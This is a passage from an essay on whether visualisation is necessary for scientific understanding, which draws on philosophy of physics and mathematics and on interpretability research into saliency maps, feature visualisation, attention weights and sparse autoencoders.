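The picture was also limited. The wave for one particle spreads through ordinary space, but the wave for $n$ particles needs a space of $3n$ dimensions, so even helium, with two electrons, needs six. Physicists still used and understood the theory, although they could not visualise most atoms directly. De Haro and de Regt conclude that visualisation is a "contingently dominant" tool, meaning that many scientists prefer it but could use others. *Visualizability and Intelligibility*, a chapter of de Regt's book, cites Feynman diagrams as further evidence that visualisation is a good tool.

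The skills can change. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, an early statement of the account, hold that a theory may become intelligible over time. Physics students now routinely learn matrices, and people who work on neural networks use them daily, because the weights between two layers form a matrix.

Mößner (2014), in *Visual Information and Scientific Understanding*, argues that the facts about human abilities support the opposite view. She thinks some pictures are indispensable to learning, because a good diagram shows the relationships among many items, frees the reader's memory for thinking, and draws on people's evolved ability to spot patterns. One of her examples is Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape, a task she thought computers could not do. Neural networks trained on the volunteers' answers have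 since learned to reproduce them closely. The rest of her evidence shows that pictures make learning easier, which de Regt accepts, but not that the students could never have learned the same things in another way.

### What Heisenberg meant by *anschaulich*

Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics lacked *Anschaulichkeit*. The word comes from a German verb for looking at, and its adjective, *anschaulich*, can mean "visualisable" or "intuitive". Heisenberg answered him using the second meaning. *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics* (Heisenberg, 1927) begins by saying that people understand a theory intuitively when they can imagine its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have seen that applying it leads to no contradictions. His example is Einstein's finite three-dimensional space, which conflicts with everyday ideas of space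 but has consequences people can still think through.

He then showed what such reasoning looks like. To find an electron's position with a microscope, a physicist has to bounce light off it. A shorter wavelength gives a more precise position but also knocks the electron harder, which makes its momentum less certain. If $q_1$ is the imprecision in position and $p_1$ the imprecision in momentum, then roughly

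$$p_1 q_1 \sim h$$

It follows, with no further calculation, that nobody can watch an electron travel around a hydrogen atom, because light with a wavelength short enough to show one point of the path would knock the electron off it. De Regt's test requires this kind of inference. An earlier paper, *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories*, makes clear that his account derives from Heisenberg's.

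The new definition was convenient for Heisenberg, who had a theory to defend against a popular rival. Werner and Farrelly describe him as playing on the two meanings of the word, and they doubt that he convinced his critics. Heisenberg could do without a picture of the atom itself, but he still used pictures of other things to explain his theory. The microscope is an easy scene to imagine, and his paper includes two small drawings, one of a smooth path and one of a row of separate points.

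### Physics without space

Physicists have since proposed theories that are even harder to picture. Several approaches to quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with the theory of gravity, include neither space nor time among their basic ingredients. De Haro and de Regt argue that physicists can understand such theories, which would be impossible if Schrödinger was right. Their companion paper, *Interpreting Theories without a Spacetime* (2018), likewise calls spacetime and visualisation desirable for understanding but not necessary. They answer the suggestion that human minds can work only with ordinary Euclidean space by citing physicists' long and successful use of non-Euclidean geometries.

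Philosophers had already argued over a milder case. John Earman defended a reading of general relativity in which no genuine physical quantity changes over time. Tim Maudlin called the reasoning "both formally correct and completely crazy". Earman replied that anyone who found it counterintuitive should consider retraining their intuitions. De Haro and de Regt think the two disagreed about what makes a theory intelligible. They side with Earman because intuitions partly reflect training.

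They describe three ways in which physicists make sense of a theory that has no spacetime:

- They recognise a mathematical structure from another theory and use what they know of its role there.
- They interpret some terms, then work out the others from their connections to these.
- They find an approximation in which the theory resembles a familiar one, often with something like space in it.

The last method brings pictures back. In some theories built from matrices, a geometry emerges as the matrices become infinitely large, so physicists can again reason about shapes. Causal set theory is better evidence for de Regt's thesis. It starts from events and an ordering that places some of them before others. De Haro and de Regt say that physicists understand this ordering by analogy with cause and effect, without first recovering a space. In group field theory, physicists recognise the general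 form of a quantum field theory, so they can apply methods they already know.

These examples are evidence that understanding a theory does not require a picture of what it describes. They are weaker evidence that physicists can work without any pictures, since an ordering of events is easy to draw as dots joined by lines, and De Haro and de Regt allow that diagrams still serve as bookkeeping. Experiments have also not yet confirmed the theories, so at most physicists understand the theories rather than the world through them. Interpretability researchers can still use the same methods. A researcher who works out what a unit does from the later units that use its output is interpreting one term through its connections to others, which doesn't require a plot.

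### Proofs that stand without their figures

Moritz Pasch, a German geometer, stated most exactly the view that pictures are dispensable. In his 1882 book, which Mancosu quotes in *Visualization in Logic and Mathematics*, Pasch accepted that a figure makes a theorem easier to grasp and helps mathematicians discover new ones. But he held that anyone willing to put in the time and effort could leave the figure out, and that a proof counted only if it was "completely independent of the figure". David Hilbert, who rebuilt geometry on new axioms in 1899, agreed, and told students that he would often use figures but never rely on them.

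Pasch and Hilbert had good reason to be strict, because a proof that relies on a figure can depend on an unstated assumption. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing a circle around each end of a line and taking a point where the circles cross. The circles cross in the drawing, but Euclid's axioms do not guarantee that they share a point. Suppose the plane contained only points with rational coordinates. Circles of radius 1 around $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ ought to meet at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, but $\sqrt{3}$ is irrational, so that plane has no such point. Mathematicians had to add an axiom to rule out such gaps.

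A person can check every step of a proof and still feel that she does not see why the theorem is true. Helge von Koch felt this way about the formula Karl Weierstrass announced in 1872 for an unbroken curve with no tangent at any point. Von Koch accepted the result but thought the formula hid the curve's shape, and with it the reason the curve had no tangent. In 1906 he described another such curve, now known as the snowflake, built by a simple geometrical construction so that anyone could sense why it had no tangent.

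In the 1980s, David Hoffman and Bill Meeks studied a surface that Celso Costa had defined by equations too complicated to reveal its geometry. They had a computer draw it, noticed that it was highly symmetrical, and used the symmetry to prove that the surface never crosses itself. The finished proof met Pasch's standard, although they had found the symmetry by looking at a picture. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they find a curve detector by looking at images and then test their account of it by setting the weights by hand.

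### Mathematics by touch and science by ear

If pictures are only a convenience, some people should be able to manage without them, and some clearly do. Many of the mathematicians in Allyn Jackson's 2002 survey, *The World of Blind Mathematicians*, worked in geometry. One was Bernard Morin, who had been blind since the age of six. He is known for his work on turning a sphere inside out, where the surface may pass through itself but must not tear or crease. Stephen Smale proved in the late 1950s that this is possible, but his proof did not make it easy to see how. Mancosu quotes the mathematician Richard Palais as saying that very few people, even experts, could picture the process in full detail.

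Bernard Morin, who was blind, worked out one of the first explicit ways to turn a sphere inside out in the 1960s and made clay models of the stages. Sighted mathematicians later built wire models and a computer-animated film to help others follow him. He had reached an understanding through thought and touch that many sighted people could not reach without a display. His example refutes the claim that pictures of the process are necessary in principle, though the film may have been necessary in practice for many of its viewers.

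Wanda Díaz-Merced, an astronomer who lost her sight as a student, studies measurements by converting them into sound, a technique called sonification. For example, a computer might raise the pitch of a note as a star brightens. Telescope detectors record numbers, so an astronomer has to choose how to present them, whether she plans to look or listen.

The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were sighted, but they made a famous discovery in 1958 with the help of a loudspeaker. They were recording from single neurons in the visual part of a cat's brain, and had connected the electrode to the speaker so that they could hear the neuron fire. They shone spots of light onto the cat's retina, using an optical instrument that held slides, and got little response. Then, as they were inserting a slide, the neuron suddenly fired in a rapid burst. Hubel recalled in his 1981 Nobel lecture that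 the neuron was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's glass edge moving across the retina, and not to the spot. They later found many neurons that respond to lines at particular angles.

Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit, much as Hubel and Wiesel looked for what made a neuron respond. Hubel and Wiesel's case shows that the answer can come as sound, even when nobody expects it. They heard the neuron's response, but images were still useful because the input was visual, and they had to examine the slide and its shadow to find out what the neuron was responding to.

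### Sight and the sense of space

A defender of pictures can object that Morin still thought spatially. Jackson reports that Morin traced his spatial imagination to handling objects. His achievement may therefore show only that people can do without sight. They may still need some inner sense of shape, which most people get from pictures.

The best reply is that this objection is about how people think rather than how information is displayed. If touch, sound or words can give someone the same spatial understanding as a picture, then pictures are convenient in de Regt's sense. The claim that all understanding needs spatial thought would require separate evidence, and the known cases do not settle it. Mößner mentions people described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks who went blind and lost the ability to form any mental images, yet still learned facts about their surroundings through their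 other senses. But learning such facts is much easier than turning a sphere inside out, and a person without mental images may still have a sense of space.

The answer may also depend on the subject. A sphere is a spatial object, so it is no surprise that Morin thought about it spatially. A network is spatial only by analogy, as when researchers call a feature a direction, and they can use algebra to work with that analogy. Two directions are at right angles when their dot product is zero, in 512 dimensions just as in two. A researcher can use this rule to find out whether changing one feature will affect the reading of another, without having to imagine a 512-dimensional space, which no one can do.

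### Working without a theory

A more serious difficulty with the physics examples is that quantum physicists could give up their picture of the atom because they had a compact theory to master instead. A few equations covered every atom, and a physicist who practised with them could learn to anticipate the results. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of large language models. A model's weights describe it exactly, but there may be billions of them, and no amount of practice would allow a person to tell what the model does by reading them. De Regt's test requires a theory whose consequences someone can recognise, so it offers little help to researchers who are still looking for one.

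One reply is that researchers have short descriptions of what some small parts of a network do. For example, someone who knows that an attention head links each word to the one before it can predict the head's behaviour on a new text. But these descriptions cover only a small part of any large model, and researchers often found the parts they describe by looking at a plot.

A better reply is that Hubel and Wiesel had no theory of the visual cortex that would have led them to try a line, and a noise alerted them to the response. So people who lack a theory need some way to notice what they are not looking for, but it does not necessarily have to be a picture. For a single unit, whose activation is one number that rises and falls, a sound can work about as well as a graph.

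It is less clear that listening would work for a whole network. Vig's tool can show hundreds of attention heads side by side, and a viewer can glance from one to another, whereas few people could make sense of hundreds of sounds at once. This advantage of pictures also has a limit. Bricken and colleagues extracted as many as 131,072 features from their small model, and a person who spent ten seconds on each feature's dashboard would need about 364 hours to see them all.

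## The view that pictures mislead

Offert thinks visualisation hinders an intuitive grasp of a network as well as helping it, because a picture of the network's internals has been interpreted twice before anyone looks at it. The first interpretation is dimensionality reduction, in which somebody chooses a mathematical summary to draw. The second is regularisation, which penalises unnatural images in feature visualisation. It pushes the image towards what occurs in photographs, so viewers see natural-looking shapes whether or not the unit depends on them.

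Offert notes that mathematicians have put a limit on the damage from the first step. The result he cites, by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss, concerns moving $n$ points into a space of $k$ dimensions. In a standard version, an analyst can do this so that no squared distance changes by more than a proportion $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

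For 1,000 points and changes of up to 50 percent, $k$ must be at least 332, so the guarantee does not cover a two-dimensional plot.

Offert also doubts that a network's internal states match human concepts at all. His example is word embeddings, in which a small network assigns a list of numbers to each word in a collection of texts. To complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program subtracts the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adds the list for "woman". The result may not match any word exactly, so the program ranks the words nearest to it. Offert calls a result that matches no word a non-concept, because people can describe it only in terms of things it is not. A picture of an internal state likewise gives a familiar form to something that may match no human concept.

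Offert's main case is a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography. The researcher Gabriel Goh synthesised images that the classifier rated least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the developers had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Offert objects that "not pornographic" has no appearance of its own, and that a human choice had given it one. But the example also counts in favour of pictures, since the images gave Goh a clue about training data that Yahoo had not released.

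Offert advises researchers who want intuitive interpretations to show many images of an internal state rather than let a single image stand for it. Olah and colleagues' fur detector supports this advice, because one image had suggested dogs' heads and only a varied set corrected the impression. However, every image in such a set still goes through a penalty, and Offert says he has no general solution. His argument also shows only that pictures involve interpretation, which is equally true of a written label such as "dog fur". Researchers still have to test whether the interpretation leads people to false beliefs.

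### What two dimensions leave out

The problem of showing many dimensions in a picture is older than neural networks. In *Taming the Dimensions*, Wimsatt (1991) observed that scientists in all fields had to present large amounts of multidimensional data intelligibly, and that computers had made the misuse of pictures a practical concern. Wright's map of gene combinations shows how a two-dimensional drawing can suggest the wrong conclusion.

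The biologist Sergey Gavrilets argued in the 1990s that the valleys between Wright's peaks may mostly stop being an obstacle in a space of many dimensions. In the simplest version of his model, each combination of genes is viable or not at random, and all viable combinations are equally fit. In Wright's example of 1,000 genes in ten forms each, every combination has 9,000 neighbours that differ from it in one gene. If more than about one combination in 9,000 is viable, a viable combination has more than one viable neighbour on average, and viable neighbours link into a network that runs through the whole space. A population can then travel a long way by single mutations without losing fitness. On a flat grid, where each square touches four others, about 59 percent of the squares would have to be viable to form such a network.

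Gavrilets called these landscapes "holey" because one can draw them as a flat sheet with holes where the combinations are not viable. That drawing is also two-dimensional, but the result came from counting neighbours. The result does not prove that real populations move so freely, since fitness in nature is not assigned at random and the share of viable combinations must partly be determined by experiment. Still, it gives critics of the landscape a good reason to rely on formal models, even when the results are hard to grasp intuitively.

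In reply to complaints about missing dimensions, Ruse said that collapsing them is a problem for the whole theory, not only for its pictures. He has a point, because Wright's mathematics covered the fate of only one gene and so also left out most of the dimensions. But a biologist can count neighbours in 9,000 dimensions, which nobody can draw.

Researchers who train neural networks have a landscape of their own. The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the right ones on the training examples. It depends on every weight, so it forms a surface over a space that may have millions of dimensions, and training moves downhill on that surface. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, drew slices through it. They started from the trained weights $\theta$, chose two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, and plotted

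$$f(a, b) = L(\theta + a\delta + b\eta)$$

where $L$ is the loss. The curvature of such a slice is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface, which can hide a way down. Suppose the surface is level at some point, curves upwards with strength 1 in 990 directions, and curves downwards with strength 1 in ten. A random slice then has an expected curvature of $0.990 - 0.010 = 0.98$, and the plot shows a bowl. The point is really a saddle, from which training could continue downhill in ten directions. In high dimensions there is reason to expect saddles. If a coin toss decided whether each of 1,000 directions curved up or down, the chance of a true bowl would be $2^{-1000}$. People who imagine training as a ball rolling over hills may therefore worry too much about its getting stuck in a pit.

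Li and colleagues checked their own plots for this error by computing the most negative and most positive curvatures of the full surface at points across each plot. Where a plot looked like a bowl, the negative curvatures were tiny compared with the positive ones, so the slice had not hidden any large negative curvature. They did find another fault, which was that researchers compared the widths of valleys in such plots without correcting for the scale of the weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the outputs of a ReLU network unchanged, but it makes the valley around those weights look wider or narrower. Li and colleagues could reverse which of two networks seemed to have the wider valley by switching on a training setting that shrinks the weights. They corrected for this by scaling the random directions to match the size of the weights.

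Plots of activations depend heavily on the method used to reduce the number of dimensions. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested four methods on 28 filters known to respond to stripes and to differ in the frequency, angle and phase of those stripes. They reduced the activations to three or six dimensions, synthesised images along each one, and looked for the three known properties. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, perhaps because its directions must be at right angles to one another, and the other two methods recovered none of the properties. A researcher who did not already know about the angle would have had no sign that it was missing. Dey and colleagues also judged the images subjectively, and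 they warned of confirmation bias.

More recent work tries to avoid the problem by finding the structure in the full space and drawing it afterwards. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, use persistent homology, a method that links all activations closer together than some distance, then increases the distance and records which groups merge and at what distance. The computation does not reduce the number of dimensions, so a cluster in their diagrams cannot be an accident of flattening. Others have summarised such results as a single number to predict a network's accuracy, but Athreya and Rosen point out that a single number would no longer show which data points make up each cluster.

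### Saliency maps of randomised networks

An explanation of a network is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a faithful saliency map should at least change when the network loses what it has learned. To test this, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps for the same photographs after each stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

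The plain derivative map that Simonyan and colleagues used passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from a late layer. Guided Backprop, which computes the derivatives but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, failed. People often prefer its crisp images, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a photograph without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an edge detector can highlight the parts a viewer expects to matter, and so seem to explain the classification.

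"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why the maps resemble edges using a very small network, with one filter of three by three pixels, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. For fixed weights, the derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the derivative is also the same. Both change at an edge, so the outline appears in the map whatever the weights are.

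A third group of methods gave a mixed result. Integrated gradients compares a photograph $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $S$ is the score for the class. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map of a bird photograph. But the rank correlation between the old and new scores, which measures how far they put the pixels in the same order, fell to zero almost at once if the scores kept their signs. The outline of the bird survived because the formula multiplies by the photograph itself.

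Adebayo and colleagues added the measurement with signs after criticism of an earlier version of their paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined that version's result for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network, which raises the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are replaced with zeros in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation settled at about 0.4 after randomisation, roughly what they got by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they also restored the signs, it fell to zero. They concluded only that the test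 had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and did not claim that the method is trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the verdict on Guided Backprop in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a digit image contains nothing except the digit, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps for an untrained network highlighted both objects, whereas Guided Backprop maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. So Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

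Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backprop also did better than the plain derivative in a different test of faithfulness, which involves blurring patches of the photograph and measuring how the network's output changes. They showed that a map of pure noise can get an excellent score for sensitivity to randomisation, because two unrelated patterns of noise hardly resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because if the lower layers do not respond to part of the photograph, such as the surface of a lake, that part cannot affect the output. These points do not explain why some maps stayed similar when every layer was random, but they are a good reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test.

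Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports large changes after randomisation. Such changes cannot establish that a map is faithful, given Binder and colleagues' result about noise. The dispute did settle that viewers cannot judge a map's faithfulness by how sensible it looks.

### Feature visualisation in ordinary networks

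The evidence against feature visualisation is more recent. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They then asked whether anything similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with.

Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1, the classifier in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, and synthesised images for the units in its last layer. Each of these units stands for one known class, such as cats, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. If a synthesised cat explains how the network handles photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs throughout the network. Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity of the activations in each layer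 by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their test covered last-layer units in one network, so it doesn't show that a picture of a curve detector in an early layer is wrong. But it undermines the idea that someone can learn from the image for "cat" how the network gets from fur and ears to the label.

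Their theoretical argument applies to any method that searches for the input with the highest activation. Knowing where a function is highest and lowest usually says little about the rest of it. Take two units that each receive two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both units have their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$, so perfect visualisations of them would be identical. Yet for the input $(1, 0)$, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

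Geirhos and colleagues prove results for twelve classes of function about what visualisations can guarantee. Someone who knows only a unit's maximum and minimum activation can always guess the value halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation for a new input will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. These guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

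These are worst-case results, and a real network may be much more predictable than the functions in the proofs. Researchers also seldom rely on the extremes alone. The seven arguments for curve detectors included measured responses to many intermediate angles, which the extremes leave out. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods.

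### Attention weights and top examples

An attention plot displays numbers that the network uses, without dimensionality reduction or a penalty, but viewers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A transformer multiplies each attention weight by the corresponding token's value vector, then adds up the results. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The plot would show a thicker line for the first token, even though it contributes less.

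Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention mostly in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. They found that the attention weights often had little correlation with derivative-based measures of each word's influence. They also kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for alternative weights, and often found sets that fell on quite different words but left the output almost unchanged. If both sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to see why a plot of the first set should count as the explanation.

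Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text. A real network computes its weights by one procedure for all texts, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give answers similar to an ordinary network's with different attention weights. They then passed the weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The ordinary network's weights helped this model more than the alternative weights did, so they contained information about the task. On some datasets, however, equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones, so a plot of attention could explain little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Their results support checking attention on each task before relying on the plots.

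Lists of top examples have a similar weakness, even though they consist of real inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT. A unit's top sentences might share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of English. A researcher with a single dataset would have seen one convincing theme and had little reason to look further.

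Since 2025, researchers have applied the randomisation test to the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of the feature based on examples, then used that explanation to judge which words in other examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random copies. The scores differed more in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

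Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. In the random copies, features in early and late layers alike tended to respond to one token or a few. A random network still gives each token a consistent list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to the word "river", for example. The feature's top examples would look clear and its explanation would be correct, but neither would show anything the network had learned.

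Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the feature directions at random in one version, fixed the patterns of activation at random in another, and let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start in a third. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The third version is less random than it sounds, because up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length can still change. But a good score is evidently not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

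### The format or the method

These results count against pictures only if the fault lies in the visual format rather than in a method whose numbers would mislead just as much in a table. For Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, the main fault is in the method, because the values hardly change when the network's weights are randomised. The attention dispute was about what the attention weights mean, and printing them as decimals would not resolve it. A table would not help with the two units that have the same maximum and minimum either, because the visualisation never contained the missing information.

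The format does seem to be at fault in the case of integrated gradients. A numerical comparison of the signed scores before and after randomisation would have shown no relationship, while a person comparing the images would have seen the same bird twice. Sundararajan and Taly blamed dropping the signs, and recommended improving the picture by showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. But Adebayo and colleagues also tried separate colours, and the outline of the digit was still prominent in the maps of networks trained on shuffled labels. People easily recognise a shape, even when the useful information is in the colours inside it.

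Using pictures can also do harm by changing what researchers compute. Researchers squeeze 512 dimensions into two to plot them, which a table would not require, and they penalise unnatural images so that people can recognise the result. When researchers maximised CaffeNet's bell pepper unit without such a penalty, they got noise that was useless to a human viewer but arguably answered their question more accurately. This is the part of Offert's argument that the evidence supports best.

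Researchers would still have to summarise without pictures, however, and a single number can leave out even more than a plot. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. One popular kind accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, but it recovered only three of the features. That percentage could mislead researchers even without a picture. None of these studies measured how much the visual format adds to such errors, which would require giving some people a picture and others the same values as text or numbers.

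## Whether a picture's content can be put into words or numbers

Comparing a picture with the same values in text or numbers is fair only if the text or numbers can express everything in the picture. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that they can. Their arguments were about maps, photographs and micrographs, and apply only partly to neural networks, because a plot of a network starts out as an array of numbers.

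### Figures in scientific arguments

In *Visual Representations and Confirmation* (2005), Laura Perini argues that the figures in journal articles help support the articles' conclusions, partly through their visual format. She holds that attempts to explain this support by first translating the figures into sentences "will not succeed".

Perini's point is mainly about reasoning, not about content that sentences leave out. In *Explanation in Two Dimensions* (2005), she finds that language can express the content of the diagrams molecular biologists use, often concisely. *Visual Representation*, her encyclopedia entry, considers a table of results whose rows and columns help readers see how the values are related. A reader who got the same values in one long series could reach the same conclusion, but by different reasoning. A philosopher who wants to know how scientists reasoned therefore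 has to study the figures they used, but this doesn't show that the scientists needed those figures.

For some figures, a translation is too hard for people to use. For example, a list of coordinates can give the position of every atom in a large molecule. People can understand each entry, but they can't work out the molecule's shape because there are too many relations to calculate. Perini calls the diagram necessary in such cases, which here means that human readers need it in practice.

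She also says pictures have an advantage over words, because someone who can read electron micrographs can understand one that shows a structure nobody has seen or named. Like the example of GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors, this is evidence that captions can't replace pictures, but not that lists of pixel values can't. Perini adds that a micrograph counts as evidence because the sample affected where the electrons landed. Activations are similarly linked to the network that computed them, and the link is equally strong whether a program prints them as a table or a heat map.

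### Density and the map of Manhattan

The philosopher Nelson Goodman identified a feature of pictures that could make exact translation impossible. In written English, a reader can settle whether a mark is an "a" or a "d". Other systems are dense, meaning that between any two characters there is room for a third, which may have a different meaning. A mercury thermometer is dense if every difference in height, however small, stands for a difference in temperature. A digital thermometer that shows whole degrees is not, because it has no reading between 20 and 21. *Iconic Properties are Lost when Translating Visual Graphics to Text for Accessibility* (Coppin, Li and Carnevale, 2016) explains that Goodman classed both pictures and diagrams as dense. He thought they differed in how many of their features matter. In a line graph, only the line's position matters, whereas in a pencil drawing, the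 line's thickness and darkness may matter too.

Nobody can tell exactly which character a mark in a dense system belongs to, since every measurement has some error. This is a problem for Perini's account of how pictures can be true, which relies on naming each picture and stating in language what it represents. Meynell (2013), in *Parsing pictures*, objects that the method fails for electron micrographs, whose identity depends on exact shades of grey. Perini treats them as a special case, but Meynell thinks they are typical pictures and important to science.

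Kitcher and Varzi (2000), in *Some Pictures Are Worth 2ℵ0 Sentences*, try to count what a picture contains. Their example is a bare outline of Manhattan with an arrow pointing north. They treat the outline as a continuous line, which has $2^{\aleph_0}$ points. That is more than the number of whole numbers, $\aleph_0$, although both are infinite. Any two short stretches of the outline stand for two places on the shore, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the map gives the direction from one to the other. If the map is reasonably accurate, a sentence of this form is then true:

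$$P_1 \text{ lies within } \varphi \text{ of the direction } \theta \text{ east of north from } P_2$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle measured on the map and $\varphi$ is a margin of error. There are $2^{\aleph_0}$ pairs of stretches, so Kitcher and Varzi conclude that the map is worth that many true sentences.

Perini replies in her encyclopedia entry that one complicated expression describing the whole shape might do as well as infinitely many sentences. For example, the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ covers every point on a circle. Her reply doesn't work for every imaginable outline, because a language with a finite alphabet has only $\aleph_0$ expressions of finite length, and there are more curves than that. This limit is also awkward for Kitcher and Varzi, because it means nobody could write down most of the sentences they count.

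### The array behind the plot

The argument from density fails for plots of networks. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, and 32 bits allow at most $2^{32}$ values, or about 4.3 billion. The display is usually coarser. A heat map with 36 cells and 256 shades of grey can show $256^{36} = 2^{288}$ different pictures, and a list of 36 whole numbers identifies any one of them exactly. A program can tell shade 100 from shade 101 even if a viewer can't.

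Kitcher and Varzi anticipate an objection of this kind, since their printed map is also made of dots. They reply that even if the number of stretches is finite, the margin $\varphi$ can take $2^{\aleph_0}$ values, so there are still that many true sentences. The same argument applies to a single attention weight of 0.9. "The weight is within $\varphi$ of 0.9" is true for every positive $\varphi$, and all these sentences follow from the numeral. By this count, one number implies as many sentences as the map does, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a picture to numbers.

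A plot has no content beyond its array and the settings used to draw it, such as the order of the rows, the colour scale and the labels. Anyone can write these settings down, and another program could use them with the array to redraw the picture exactly. The plot often has less content than the array, because rounding to 256 shades discards most of the precision. A feature visualisation doesn't need a colour scale, since it is already an array of colour values.

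A person who has read an image's million colour values has all the information but can't take it in, so she arguably still doesn't know what the image looks like. Mößner (2018) takes this kind of possibility seriously in *Visual Representations in Science*, and asks whether pictures are especially good at conveying certain kinds of knowledge. Not knowing what the image looks like matters for understanding a network only if seeing it would help her explain, predict or change what the network does.

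### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, provide the terms for this difference. Two representations are informationally equivalent if someone can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences are quick and easy from both. According to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, the distinction grew out of a 1970s debate among psychologists about whether people have image-like mental representations.

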